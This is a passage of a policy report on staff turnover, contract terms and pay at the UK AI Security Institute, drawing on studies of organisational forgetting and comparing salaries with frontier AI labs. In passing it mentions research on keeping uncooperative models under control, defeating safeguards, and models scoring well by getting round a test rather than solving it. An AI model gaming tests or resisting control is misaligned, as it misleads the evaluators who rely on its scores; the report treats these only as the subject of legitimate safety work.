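Fixed terms also distort the statistics. At an institute where everyone serves exactly two years, turnover in the first year is zero, which looks perfect. Once the institute has recruited evenly for a while, half the staff leave every year, and current staff have served one year on average. Of these measures, only the survival curve makes the pattern obvious, because it stays at 100% for 24 months and then drops to zero.

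It is unclear how much of the UK institute works this way. DSIT's *Response* to a request about appointments since July 2024 confirmed that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute, some on short-term appointments, but did not give their share of the technical team. That share matters because a team of 100 with 15 temporary members can plan around their departures, while one with 80 would have to replace most of its staff every two years.

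### The comparison with other digital leaders

In autumn 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, asked whether departments were losing chief digital and information officers, who run their technology, faster than they recruited them. Bonnie Wang, a director at DSIT, replied on 4 November that they were not. The committee published her reply as *Letter from the Director for Digital Strategy and Assurance* (2025), and Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, sets out its main figures under the same title.

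Wang put the officers' median tenure at around 3.6 years, compared with 2.5 years for senior civil servants generally. Of the 24 posts, 15 had been held by the same person for at least two years, five had been filled more recently, and four were vacant or about to be. Wang described the turnover as normal career progression and planned succession.

The median tenure of 3.6 years seems to cover only people who were in post at the time. It would therefore leave out an officer who had resigned after eight months, as well as any vacant post. The figure is reasonable evidence that most departments had an experienced technology chief in late 2025, but weak evidence of how long a newly appointed one will stay.

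It would also be an unfair benchmark for the UK institute. When Wang wrote her letter, nobody there could have reached the 2.5-year median for senior civil servants, let alone 3.6 years. Under the assumptions above about the technical team's growth, the median researcher on the August 2025 team had joined around October 2024. Even if nobody left and the institute hired no one else, its median tenure would not reach 3.6 years until spring 2028. Staff on 24-month contracts could not reach 3.6 years without an extension.

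### Who has stayed at the top

The AI Security Institute's leaders are public figures, so outsiders can follow each of them. Its directors have changed quickly. Ilott was director in November 2024 and became an interim director general at DSIT in August 2025. That December, Beaumont wrote as director that he had joined only a few months earlier. By June 2026 he was interim director, according to the institute's *About* page. At the end of November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell signed a letter to the prime minister as the institute's directors.

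The scientific leadership has been steadier. Hogarth announced the arrival of Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield in February 2024, and in June 2026 the institute's website still listed them as chief scientist and research director, respectively. Hogarth was still chair, three years after he started. Because the institute's main job is testing models, keeping its scientists probably matters more than keeping its directors, though two research leaders are a tiny sample from a technical team of 100.

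Ilott left the institute for a more senior job in the department it then belonged to, so he counts as a leaver in the institute's turnover but not in the Civil Service's. Useful figures would list moves within government separately from resignations and expired contracts.

Outsiders could work out the total number of leavers from two facts about recruitment:

leavers = recruits − growth in headcount

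The institute had a technical team of 100 in August 2025, and Narayan put it at "over a hundred" in October 2026. It was recruiting in both months. If the team barely grew, nearly every recruit replaced someone who had left, but if it grew to 150, the institute may have lost hardly anyone. An exact headcount and the number of people hired each year would show how many people had left, without identifying any staff.

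## What turnover does to an organisation's work

Turnover matters only if it damages the work, and researchers who have tested whether it does disagree widely. Some estimated that organisations lose nearly all their knowledge within a year, others that they lose almost none. Few had records detailed enough to show how much of this loss was due to people leaving.

### Shipyards and aircraft factories

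During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of nearly identical design, and needed less labour for each one as their workers gained experience. Economists had usually measured a yard's experience by the total number of ships it had built. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple instead gave older experience less weight, using a depreciation formula like the one for an institute's know-how. They estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its know-how from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would have about 3% left (0.75¹²). Adding the yards' hiring and departure rates to the calculation, to account for turnover, did not explain the loss.

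If AI testing worked like this, it would matter little who stayed, because even an institute that kept everybody would constantly have to relearn its job. But the estimate has not held up well. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used original records from the National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building. He found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design slows down for a while, which could easily look like forgetting in cruder data.

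Rising output per worker is also an unreliable sign of learning. Thompson found in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997) that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose as investment in equipment increased and quality fell. More of its ships developed fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of the crew. Judging a testing institute by tests completed per researcher could be misleading in the same way, because a team that has lost its best people can keep up its pace for a long time by running shallower tests.

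Lockheed cut production of its L-1011 airliner sharply in the mid-1970s and later raised it again. The later planes needed more labour than a simple learning curve would predict. The best-known aircraft study, Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), attributes the extra labour to forgetting and estimates that Lockheed lost roughly 40% of its production experience each year.

Three other economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, thought that most of the extra cost came from ordinary disruptions to production. Clement (2011) summarises their argument in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at another manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in the 1980s, so they knew that late deliveries and strikes tended to disrupt assembly, as did airlines that demanded parts from unfinished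 planes for their grounded ones. A model that included these disruptions closely matched the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without including any organisational forgetting. It also left forgetting a much smaller role at Lockheed, though the economists had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a proxy.

They also found that costs rose slightly just before and after strikes, then quickly returned to their usual level. Clement reports their explanation that supervisors and managers took over the production line during a strike, which preserved the knowledge. This is weak evidence about resignations, since strikers come back, but it does suggest that an organisation can briefly do without many of its workers if the people who know how the whole process fits together stay.

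### Ambulance crews

All of these economists had to work mainly with records for whole factories. When a factory gets slower, such records can't show whether workers have grown rusty or left. The remedies differ, since rusty workers need practice, while a factory that keeps losing workers may need to pay them more.

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, were able to tell the two apart using records from Mississippi's health department, which had logged every ambulance run since 1991, including which paramedic attended. By 2005, the records covered about 613,000 runs for injuries. David and Brachet measured a paramedic's experience by how many of these runs the paramedic had attended, and performance by the minutes from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 over the period they analysed, 2001 to 2005. Dispatchers sent the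 nearest available ambulance regardless of who was in it, so experienced paramedics did not systematically get the easier patients.

In their model, a company's stock of experience has three parts:

company's experience = λ × past experience of stayers + γ × past experience of leavers + recent runs

Here λ (lambda) is the share of past experience that remains useful after three months if the paramedic stays, and γ (gamma) is the share that remains useful if the paramedic leaves. A departure would cause no extra loss of experience if the two were equal, while the company would lose all of the leaver's experience at once if γ were zero. The full model also allows a newcomer's recent runs to count for more or less than a veteran's, but David and Brachet could not estimate that difference precisely.

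They estimated λ at 0.77 and γ at 0.37. Repeating the calculation for later quarters gives these figures:

| Time since the experience | Still useful if the paramedic stays | Still useful if the paramedic leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 37% |
| 6 months | 59% | 14% |
| 1 year | 35% | 2% |

Over three months, a company loses 23% of an employee's past experience through fading skills if the employee stays, and a further 40 percentage points if they leave. David and Brachet attributed about 62% of all forgetting to turnover. A company keeps a little of what departing employees knew, presumably because their colleagues learned some of it, but hardly any of it lasts a year.

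Once David and Brachet compared ambulance runs within the same area, companies' hiring and departure rates had almost no relationship with performance. Their explanation is that the rates don't measure how experienced the leavers were. This may be why Argote, Beckman and Epple found so little when they added turnover rates to the shipyard data.

These percentages measure lost experience, not lost performance. A paramedic with 50% more experience got patients to hospital only about 40 seconds sooner, roughly 2% of the average time. An ambulance company could therefore lose most of its experience and become only slightly slower.

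Whether an AI institute could do the same depends on how its inexperienced testers fail. If they reach the same result a day later, turnover is an inconvenience. But in a case like the anthrax test, a novice who gives up too early gets the wrong answer.

David and Brachet also studied why paramedics who stayed lost some of their skill. Each extra day since a paramedic's last injury call added about a second to the next one. Attending medical emergencies, such as strokes, did little to keep up their speed with injuries. By analogy, a researcher who spends a year on reports and recruitment may get worse at testing models, even though the institute would record another year of tenure.

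### Turnover in organisations generally

The largest body of evidence comes from comparing organisations with high and low turnover. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (2013), a meta-analysis by Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw, pooled 110 independent correlations from earlier studies and found an average correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance. This is a weak relationship. If one picked two organisations at random, the one with lower turnover would perform better about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if turnover and performance were unrelated.

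The average combines very different kinds of departure. The correlation was −0.15 when people chose to leave and −0.17 when employers cut jobs, but only −0.01 when employers dismissed individuals. Managers usually dismiss people whose work disappoints them, so the chance of a better replacement offsets the loss of experience. When a frontier lab hires away a government tester, it has picked someone it thinks is good, so a better replacement is less likely.

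Neither figure proves that turnover causes the damage, because staff also leave organisations that are already in trouble, and this alone would produce a negative correlation. But a weak negative relationship across so many samples would be surprising if departures were harmless or beneficial on balance.

*Collective turnover*, a later and larger meta-analysis of 159 studies, again links turnover to worse performance. The relationship was curved, so the harm from one more departure depends on how many came before it. Departures also tended to prompt further departures. This could matter more than the average effect for a small institute, where the resignation of a respected team leader may prompt several colleagues to consider their own job offers.

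### Schools and purchasing offices

A fairer test of cause and effect would compare public bodies that were forced to replace their staff with similar ones that were not. Brazilian elections come close to this. Mayors there control most primary schools and appoint many of the headmasters, so school staff often change when a new party wins the mayor's office.

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the ruling party barely lost an election with towns where it barely won. The result of a very close race is almost a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Where the party changed, new people took over managerial and lower-level jobs across municipal services, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower.

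In an earlier draft with the same title, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) found that a change of party raised the share of headmasters replaced within a year by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers by 11. The fall in test scores was about a third as large as the gains from some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes.

They then ruled out several other explanations. In local schools outside the mayor's control, staff replacement did not rise and scores did not fall, so the cause was not a recession or a crime wave affecting the whole town. Lower spending was not the cause either, since the new administrations did not spend less overall and at first gave education a larger share of the budget. The effect was also the same whether the winning party was on the left or the right. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023)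 reproduced the main results with only minor differences in the calculations.

Part of the damage came from the replacements, since the new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education. But Akhtari and colleagues calculated that this could not explain the whole drop. Staff in the affected schools also reported less collaboration, fewer programmes for pupils, and problems with teacher training and staff meetings. Turnover can therefore disrupt an organisation's routines as well as lower the quality of its staff, so an AI institute that replaced every leaver with someone equally talented might still perform worse for a few months.

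*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) analyses 16 million purchases by public bodies in Russia. Some buyers consistently paid more than others for the same narrowly defined item. Individual officials and the organisations they worked for together accounted for 39% of the variation in price, and the buyers who paid less also spent the money better in other respects. Such differences affect how much a government would lose by replacing its best officials with average ones.

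That is a large share for work as routine as buying standard goods, and individuals probably matter at least as much in AI research. But the 39% combines the effects of officials and organisations, so it can't be used to estimate what a public body loses when a particular person leaves. If most of the difference lies in the organisation, a good office can train an ordinary recruit into a good buyer.

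### DARPA's fixed terms

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the American military, is the best counter-example to the idea that a capable public body must keep its experts. Its roughly 100 programme managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government. They usually stay for three to five years, and their security badges show the date they are due to leave. With an average term of four years, about a quarter leave each year, yet the agency has a strong claim to be the most successful research agency in the world. Its early computer network, ARPANET, was a forerunner of the internet.

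DARPA adopted short terms to get the benefits of turnover. A manager with four years to achieve something has little reason to protect an old project, and a successor can drop a failing programme without admitting a mistake. Short terms may also attract able people who would never make a career in government.

When a programme manager leaves, contracting and finance staff remain, as do technical support contractors, who may work for several managers in succession. The other members of the manager's office leave at different times. Applicants for funding still answer a version of the questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, drew up for judging proposals. They have to explain without jargon what they are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in their approach, and how to tell whether it has worked.

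DARPA has no laboratories of its own. A programme manager chooses a problem, picks research teams at universities and companies, and decides which teams keep their funding. The researchers work for those universities and companies, and still have their jobs after the manager leaves.

The UK institute resembles DARPA when it gives grants to outside researchers, and short terms may do more good than harm for that work. But its main job is testing models, and its own staff design and run the tests. When one of them leaves, the institute loses someone who could both do the work and judge it. A new DARPA manager funding new ideas can usefully ignore a predecessor's programme, but testing benefits from continuity. Ministers who want to know whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's need someone who can measure both in the same way.

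The institute's terms are also shorter than DARPA's. Suppose a new tester takes six months to become fully productive and improves steadily during that time. Each handover then loses about three months' work, which is 5% of a five-year term at DARPA but 12.5% of a 24-month contract at the institute, before counting the time colleagues spend on training.

DARPA's record is weaker evidence for fixed terms than its admirers sometimes assume, because the agency has also had a budget of billions of dollars, unusual freedom in hiring and a wealthy customer in the American military. There is no otherwise identical agency with permanent staff to compare it with. Its history does show that an agency can do excellent work with constant turnover when it plans for it.

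### Limiting the damage

The cheapest protection against turnover is to have at least two people who can do each important job and to keep them from leaving together. Suppose each tester has a 25% chance of leaving in a given year. If only one can run the tests for biological weapons, the institute has a 25% chance of losing this ability that year. If two can run them and decide independently whether to leave, the chance that both leave is about 6%. With three, the chance that all leave is under 2%.

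The calculation assumes that the two testers leave independently. It is too optimistic if one persuades the other to join the same company, and the second tester gives little protection if both contracts end in the same month. The 24-month approvals for the UK institute's heads of testing and alignment could expire almost together, whereas DARPA's managers come and go throughout the year. Extending one of the two appointments by six months would remove most of that risk without changing the institute's long-run turnover.

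If a leaver and their successor overlap, the successor can learn things the leaver didn't think to write down. A tester might know that one company's model behaves differently on its public website than in the version supplied for testing, but mention it only when the successor gets a strange result. The government pays two salaries for the same post during the overlap, but that is a small expense if it prevents a mistaken report to the prime minister.

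Written methods protect against both kinds of forgetting described in the ambulance study. David and Brachet argue that when a firm fails to record its experience, existing workers have nothing to refresh their memories and new ones can't draw on what their predecessors learned. For an AI institute, the most useful records may be those of mistakes, such as a test that seemed to show a dangerous ability until someone noticed that the answers were on the internet. Researchers rarely publish such mistakes, so without these records a newcomer would have to repeat them.

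Rules may help the least effective staff most. Best and colleagues found that a Russian policy favouring domestic suppliers in public tenders improved results substantially, but only when ineffective officials carried it out. A detailed testing manual could similarly raise the standard of a depleted team without adding much to a strong one. The manual's success would not mean that the institute no longer needed strong testers.

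Software can preserve a method more exactly than a manual, because a successor can run it. Inspect, which the UK institute released as open-source software in May 2024, divides a test into three parts. A dataset contains the questions or tasks. A "solver" sets how the model tackles them, for example whether it gets one attempt or can use a web browser and write code. A "scorer" grades each answer as right or wrong, using either a fixed rule or another model. Inspect saves a log of the whole run.

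Suppose the researcher who wrote a cyber security test has left, and a company supplies a new model. A colleague can run the old test on that model in Inspect, with the same tools and scoring, and compare the results with last year's. If the score looks too good, the colleague can read the log and check whether the model solved the problem or found a way around it. Without shared software like Inspect, a successor might have to rebuild the test from a description in a report, and small differences in the instructions or tools could change the score more than any real difference between the models.

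Another advantage of open-source software is that people can learn it before they join. Inspect already has many outside users, so the institute can recruit testers who need days to get used to its tools instead of the months they might otherwise have needed. A researcher who leaves can also keep improving the software from elsewhere.

Inspect needs people who can judge when a test is out of date, and it needs maintenance as companies change how outsiders connect to their models. The institute has reason to keep some of its tests secret, particularly those on chemical and biological weapons. Few people see the code for these tests, so losing someone from a team working on them is likely to do more harm than losing someone from the team behind Inspect.

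### From shipyards to AI research

The percentages from these studies don't transfer to an AI institute. Shipbuilders and paramedics did similar jobs hundreds of times, and researchers could measure the results in hours of labour or minutes on the road. A team that tests frontier models has to change its methods with almost every new generation. David and Brachet point out that a departure does less harm when technology makes old experience obsolete, as in the comparison of the invented institutes A and B.

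*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, provides the closest research evidence. It studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' output of publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Output fell most among those who worked on similar ideas, while working in the same place mattered less. This suggests that the main loss was of the scientist's ideas rather than day-to-day help. The 5% to 8% figure is probably a high estimate for an ordinary resignation, since the scientists were exceptional and a former colleague can still answer some questions, but it leaves out the work the scientists would have done themselves.

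Turnover could do more harm in AI testing than it did in most of the older studies, for two reasons. The teams are small, so losing one or two people can end a whole line of work, which hardly ever happens in a shipyard. Mistakes are also much harder to notice. An ambulance company knows within the hour how long a run took, and a Brazilian school gets its test scores the following year. An institute that fails to find a dangerous ability in a model may not learn of the mistake until somebody misuses the model, and perhaps not even then. A weakened team could therefore produce confident reports for years without giving its managers or ministers any obvious reason to worry.

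An institute should investigate the effect of departures before its results get worse. It could give a new team a model it has already tested, without showing them the earlier findings, and count how many of the known weaknesses they find. If the team finds nearly all of them in a similar time, the institute has kept most of what the people who left knew about that kind of test. If the team misses half, turnover has done serious damage, even at a rate of only 10%.

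## The pay gap between government and AI companies

An institute that loses a tester has to hire a replacement in a market where companies pay far more. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was offering £145,000 for a personal assistant in London (Koopman, *Anthropic offers £145k for London personal assistant amid AI agent boom*, 2026). The UK institute's top advertised salary for a researcher is the same. But a personal assistant's job is not closely comparable to a scientist's, and the size of the pay gap depends heavily on which jobs one compares.

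### How the UK institute pays above civil service rates

Civil service pay normally depends on grade. Departments can pay technology staff more through the Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT) pay framework, but the AI Security Institute's research posts fall outside it because they require unusually deep expertise in frontier AI. Researchers get a base salary plus a "technical allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

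The 2026 rates appear in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for specialists in controlling AI agents:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
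| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The top package was also £145,000 in 2025, but it was split differently between base salary and allowance. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of an earlier advert, gives a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance.

2025: £68,770 + £76,230 = £145,000, plus a pension contribution of 0.2897 × £68,770 ≈ £19,900

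2026: £74,605 + £70,395 = £145,000, plus a pension contribution of 0.2897 × £74,605 ≈ £21,600

The base salary rose by £5,835 and the allowance fell by the same amount, so a researcher on the top package would have gained about £1,700 in pension contributions but no extra salary. Paying pension contributions on the allowance as well would cost the government another £20,400 a year for each researcher at this level.

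When the institute launched in November 2023, it advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, as The Stack reported in *Britain wants Talent*. The ceiling for standard offers has since risen by 7.4% to £145,000, which is roughly unchanged in real terms. Consumer prices rose by 2.6% in the year to November 2024 and by 3.2% in the year after that, so matching the original £135,000 took about £143,000 by November 2025, slightly less than the new ceiling. One more year of inflation at even 2% would raise that figure to nearly £146,000.

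The government can make exceptions to the pay ceiling. In August 2025 the AI Security Institute was willing to consider paying a research director more than £145,000. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office, which was taking over the institute that month, offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). The government could presumably pay as much to someone who tests whether AI models are dangerous.

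### Choosing a comparison

The closest match at a frontier lab is probably Anthropic's alignment research team in London. Its researchers train models to get round safety techniques, test ways of defeating safeguards and study how to keep an uncooperative model under control. The institute also has teams for safeguards and control. One version of Anthropic's job advert offered a salary of £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares in the company. A later copy, Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, gives £260,000 to £370,000.

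Comparing other posts gives very different gaps. Anthropic offered £250,000 to £435,000 for a London post helping to train its models, and up to £630,000 for *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026), a post developing its next generation of models. Goodfire, a smaller company that studies the inner workings of AI models, offered £150,000 to £300,000 in *Research Scientist*, a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, pays less than the UK institute even for a very senior post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*.

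| London post | Advertised salary | Compared with £145,000 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguished scientist, Alan Turing Institute | £96,000–£115,000 | £30,000–£49,000 less | 0.7–0.8 |
| Research scientist, Goodfire | £150,000–£300,000 | £5,000–£155,000 more | 1.0–2.1 |
| Alignment researcher, Anthropic | £260,000–£370,000 | £115,000–£225,000 more | 1.8–2.6 |
| Model training, Anthropic | £250,000–£435,000 | £105,000–£290,000 more | 1.7–3.0 |
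| Scaling research, Anthropic | £260,000–£630,000 | £115,000–£485,000 more | 1.8–4.3 |

The UK institute pays well for a public research body. Its pay scale starts at £65,000, whereas in June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute was offering £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year research post that required eligibility for the highest level of security clearance. The pay gap between government and AI companies is widest for people who have trained frontier models.

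The table compares the institute's best-paid researchers with everyone in a company's range, which probably makes the pay gap look smaller than it is. If Anthropic would pay £260,000, the bottom of its alignment range, to a mid-career researcher who would be at Level 4 in government, that researcher would earn about three times as much at the company. A fair comparison has to match people by experience as well as by kind of work, and job adverts rarely give enough detail to do this well.

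An advertised salary also matters only to people who could get the job. In the earlier version of its alignment advert, Anthropic told London applicants that it was prioritising its San Francisco teams and might not reply unless they were an unusually strong fit. OpenAI offered $250,000 to $445,000 plus shares for a similar job in San Francisco, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. That is roughly £190,000 to £330,000, so not many people would move from London to one of the world's most expensive cities for the salary alone.

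People from outside AI now have well-paid alternatives to government work too. In autumn 2026 Anthropic invited professors, company founders and senior engineers to apply for residencies of six weeks to six months, with no background in machine learning required. The British version paid the equivalent of £265,000 to £375,000 a year, according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026). At that rate, six months would pay £132,500 to £187,500, about what the institute's top researchers earn in a year. An institute that tried to avoid competing on pay by retraining physicists or neuroscientists would still be competing with Anthropic for them.

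### Shares, tax and the cost of closing the gap

All these figures leave out equity, the shares that employees usually receive in instalments over several years. The full gap is

pay gap = (company salary + yearly value of shares) − government salary

with pensions and other benefits added on both sides. Suppose a company offers the £260,000 salary and shares worth £400,000 over four years. The yearly gap is then £215,000, of which £100,000 comes from the shares. If the share price doubles, the gap reaches £315,000, and if the shares become worthless, it falls back to £115,000.

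Any published measure should report salary and equity separately, because companies advertise salaries, but the value of a share grant is usually private and changes constantly. For senior staff, equity can be worth far more than salary. The multimillion-dollar packages that many of the institute's staff reportedly turned down must have been mostly something other than salary, since even a £630,000 salary is only about $840,000.

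Tax narrows the gap in take-home pay. At this level, income tax and national insurance take 47% of each extra pound, so a salary gap of £115,000 leaves the researcher about £61,000 a year better off. That could still decide whether a family can buy a house in London.

The government could close the salary part of the gap cheaply. Raising ten senior researchers from £145,000 to £260,000 would cost £1.15 million a year before employer's national insurance. That is less than 2% of the institute's £66 million budget, and the government would recover nearly half of the cost in tax. Raising 100 technical staff to £260,000 would cost more than £11.5 million, or 17% of the budget, because most of them earn less than £145,000. The main obstacle to the smaller scheme is probably political, since ministers would have to defend paying ten civil servants far more than the prime minister.

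No government could sensibly match the equity that AI companies give researchers. A company that values a researcher highly enough can always raise its offer, and a public institute that tried to keep up would be spending its testing budget on bidding for staff.

### Ceilings in the United States and the European Union

American federal pay has a firmer limit. Most specialists cannot earn more than a fixed rate on the scale for senior political appointees, which was just under $200,000 in 2026. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, has its own pay bands but a similar cap. The government can approve higher salaries for a small number of critical posts. The usual American cap, about £150,000, is close to the British one but $50,000 below the bottom of OpenAI's range for alignment researchers.

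The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under EU law, hired its first technology specialists as contract agents in function group IV, the highest of the four groups. Basic pay in that group starts at roughly €4,000 a month. Allowances for families and for people who move country can add a good deal to this, and staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, but they still earn far less than they would at a frontier lab. Their contracts also cannot last more than six years in total.

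### What the gap predicts

A researcher has a financial reason to leave when

company offer − government pay > M + S

where M is the yearly pay the person would give up to keep doing government work, and S is the cost of changing jobs, such as moving house. Take three researchers for whom M + S is £50,000, £150,000 and £300,000. If companies offer £115,000 more than the government, only the first has a reason to leave. If the gap grows to £225,000, the second does too.

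By this logic, a large gap need not cause many departures. An institute that has always paid far less than companies will have hired mostly people with a high M, because the others turned it down. It should worry more when the gap suddenly widens, or when something lowers M, such as a tedious reorganisation or a new baby. Nobody publishes M, so the gap alone is not enough to predict how many people will leave. The prospect of higher pay may also change how officials behave while still in post, a separate danger that would not show up in turnover figures.

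The best evidence on recruitment comes from Mexico, where in 2011 the government was hiring community development agents to work in poor municipalities. *Strengthening State Capabilities*, by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013), reports an experiment in which the government offered 5,000 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others. The sites were assigned at random, so differences between the two groups of applicants were almost certainly due to the salary.

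The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and better previous earnings. They were at least as inclined towards public service as the other applicants, so higher pay did not appear to attract people who cared less about the work. Dal Bó and colleagues then randomly chose which suitable applicants would receive an offer, and those offered the higher salary were more likely to accept. They estimated that a 10% rise in pay would increase the supply of willing recruits by about 20%.

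That figure does not apply directly to AI researchers, because the Mexican government was competing with ordinary local jobs and its two salaries differed by a third, while Anthropic's alignment range starts 79% above the institute's ceiling. The study also covers recruitment, so it can't show whether better-paid agents stayed longer. But it is a strong response to the worry that an institute offering more money would fill up with people who care mainly about pay.

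The closest precedent for retention is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Like an AI institute, it employs specialists whom the firms they examine would like to hire. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2000 turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners was 15%, more than twice the rate for similar federal jobs. Staff named pay as the main reason for leaving. In January 2002 Congress allowed the SEC to pay as much as the better-paid banking regulators.

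Turnover did fall, but the GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) puts the rate for 2001 at 9%, so much of the improvement came before the new law. The technology bubble had burst, and law firms and brokers probably had fewer jobs to offer. This fits the inequality above, in which a fall in outside offers keeps people in post just as well as a government pay rise. A simple comparison of turnover before and after the law therefore can't isolate its effect. The GAO also found low morale and distrust between staff and managers when it returned to the agency in 2013, despite the higher pay.

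DSIT's *State of Digital Government Review* (2025) found that about half of the digital and data posts the British civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Low pay was one of several causes, along with slow recruitment. Departments often hired contractors instead, who cost around three times as much as permanent staff, so a low salary can cost more than it saves. If the same ratio held at the institute, replacing a researcher on £145,000 with a contractor would cost £435,000 a year, as much as the top salary in Anthropic's London advert for model training. The ratio comes from more ordinary technology jobs, so the real figure could be quite different.

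Contractors also take more of what they learned with them when their contracts end, so relying on them would fill immediate staffing gaps but leave the institute with less expertise of its own next year.

### Why people accept less

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, is a good example of someone with a high M. He led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining in April 2024. *Why I joined AISI* gives his two main reasons. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought he could achieve more at the institute than on a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

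Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety research at a frontier lab can speed up the development of more powerful AI, and although he thought this risk was often worth taking, he found it uncomfortable to live with day to day. A higher salary would not have removed that discomfort. For researchers who share it, the government has an advantage that companies can't easily overcome with pay.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, asked Irving in 2026 what he could do in government that he could not do at a company. He named government's closeness to national security agencies, policymakers and other governments, some of which would listen to another government more readily than to an outside research group. He also argued that companies already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at an institute with few. He therefore thought many of the safety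 researchers at companies should move to governments, though it would be bad if they all did.

The institute advertises similar attractions, including large amounts of computing power, early access to unreleased models and freedom from pressure to build products. Unlike the others, early access depends on the companies. If they stopped sharing their newest models, the institute would lose one of its best ways to attract recruits and have to pay more to hire the same people.

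Working in government can also raise what a person could earn elsewhere. Ellie O'Shea, a recruiter, told The Stack in 2023 that security clearance makes people more valuable to later employers. Someone with clearance who has spent two years testing frontier models for the government should be able to earn more than when they joined. This makes the institute more attractive to applicants, but it also makes staff harder to retain.

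Senior people seem less drawn to the mission, or at least less often persuaded by it alone. Irving thought the institute found it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones. Pay is one explanation, because the companies' top pay is far above the institute's ceiling. Senior researchers are also more likely to have mortgages, children and teams of their own, so pay may be only part of the reason.

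Irving has since left for family reasons. His partner was better off in the United States, and he told 80,000 Hours that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work. A measure based on the pay gap would not have predicted his departure. He went to a non-profit rather than a frontier lab, helping to found Resolution in Berkeley, which works on the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Other members of the institute's alignment team joined him.

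The non-profit Resolution shows a limit to the argument from mission. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and Irving promised that it could pay its researchers well. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* lists a salary of $198,000, or about £149,000, for its operations staff. A researcher who would never join a company for the money can go to a non-profit like this without giving up the mission or much of the salary. The government still has its links with ministers and security agencies, but if philanthropists keep making grants of this size, its researchers will have more alternatives that pay well and that they find morally comfortable.

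### Recruiting at a company's pace

A candidate who would accept the lower salary may still go elsewhere if the government takes months to make an offer. The institute can hire some specialists without open competition under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which allows the Civil Service Commission to make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. DSIT argued that the institute had to start work urgently and needed specialist skills that it could not find elsewhere in government.

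The Commission's "class approvals" cover a type of job in advance, so the institute can appoint several people on the same terms. In return, the institute must hold technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its appointments. The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said the process let the institute compete for highly sought-after people.

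The Commission treats these safeguards as a substitute for open competition. They guard against hiring someone who can't do the job, but protect less well against favouritism. If managers approach only people they already know, a better candidate may never hear of the post, however good the interviews are. The risk seems worth taking in a field with few experts and an urgent need for them, especially since the Commission publishes the more senior appointments.

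Hiring exceptions don't raise pay, and the temporary contracts that come with them may make the pay gap more damaging. Unlike a permanent employee, someone on a 24-month contract has to think about their next job even if they are happy in their current one. Companies can also time their offers to the end of the contract, since the date is known in advance.

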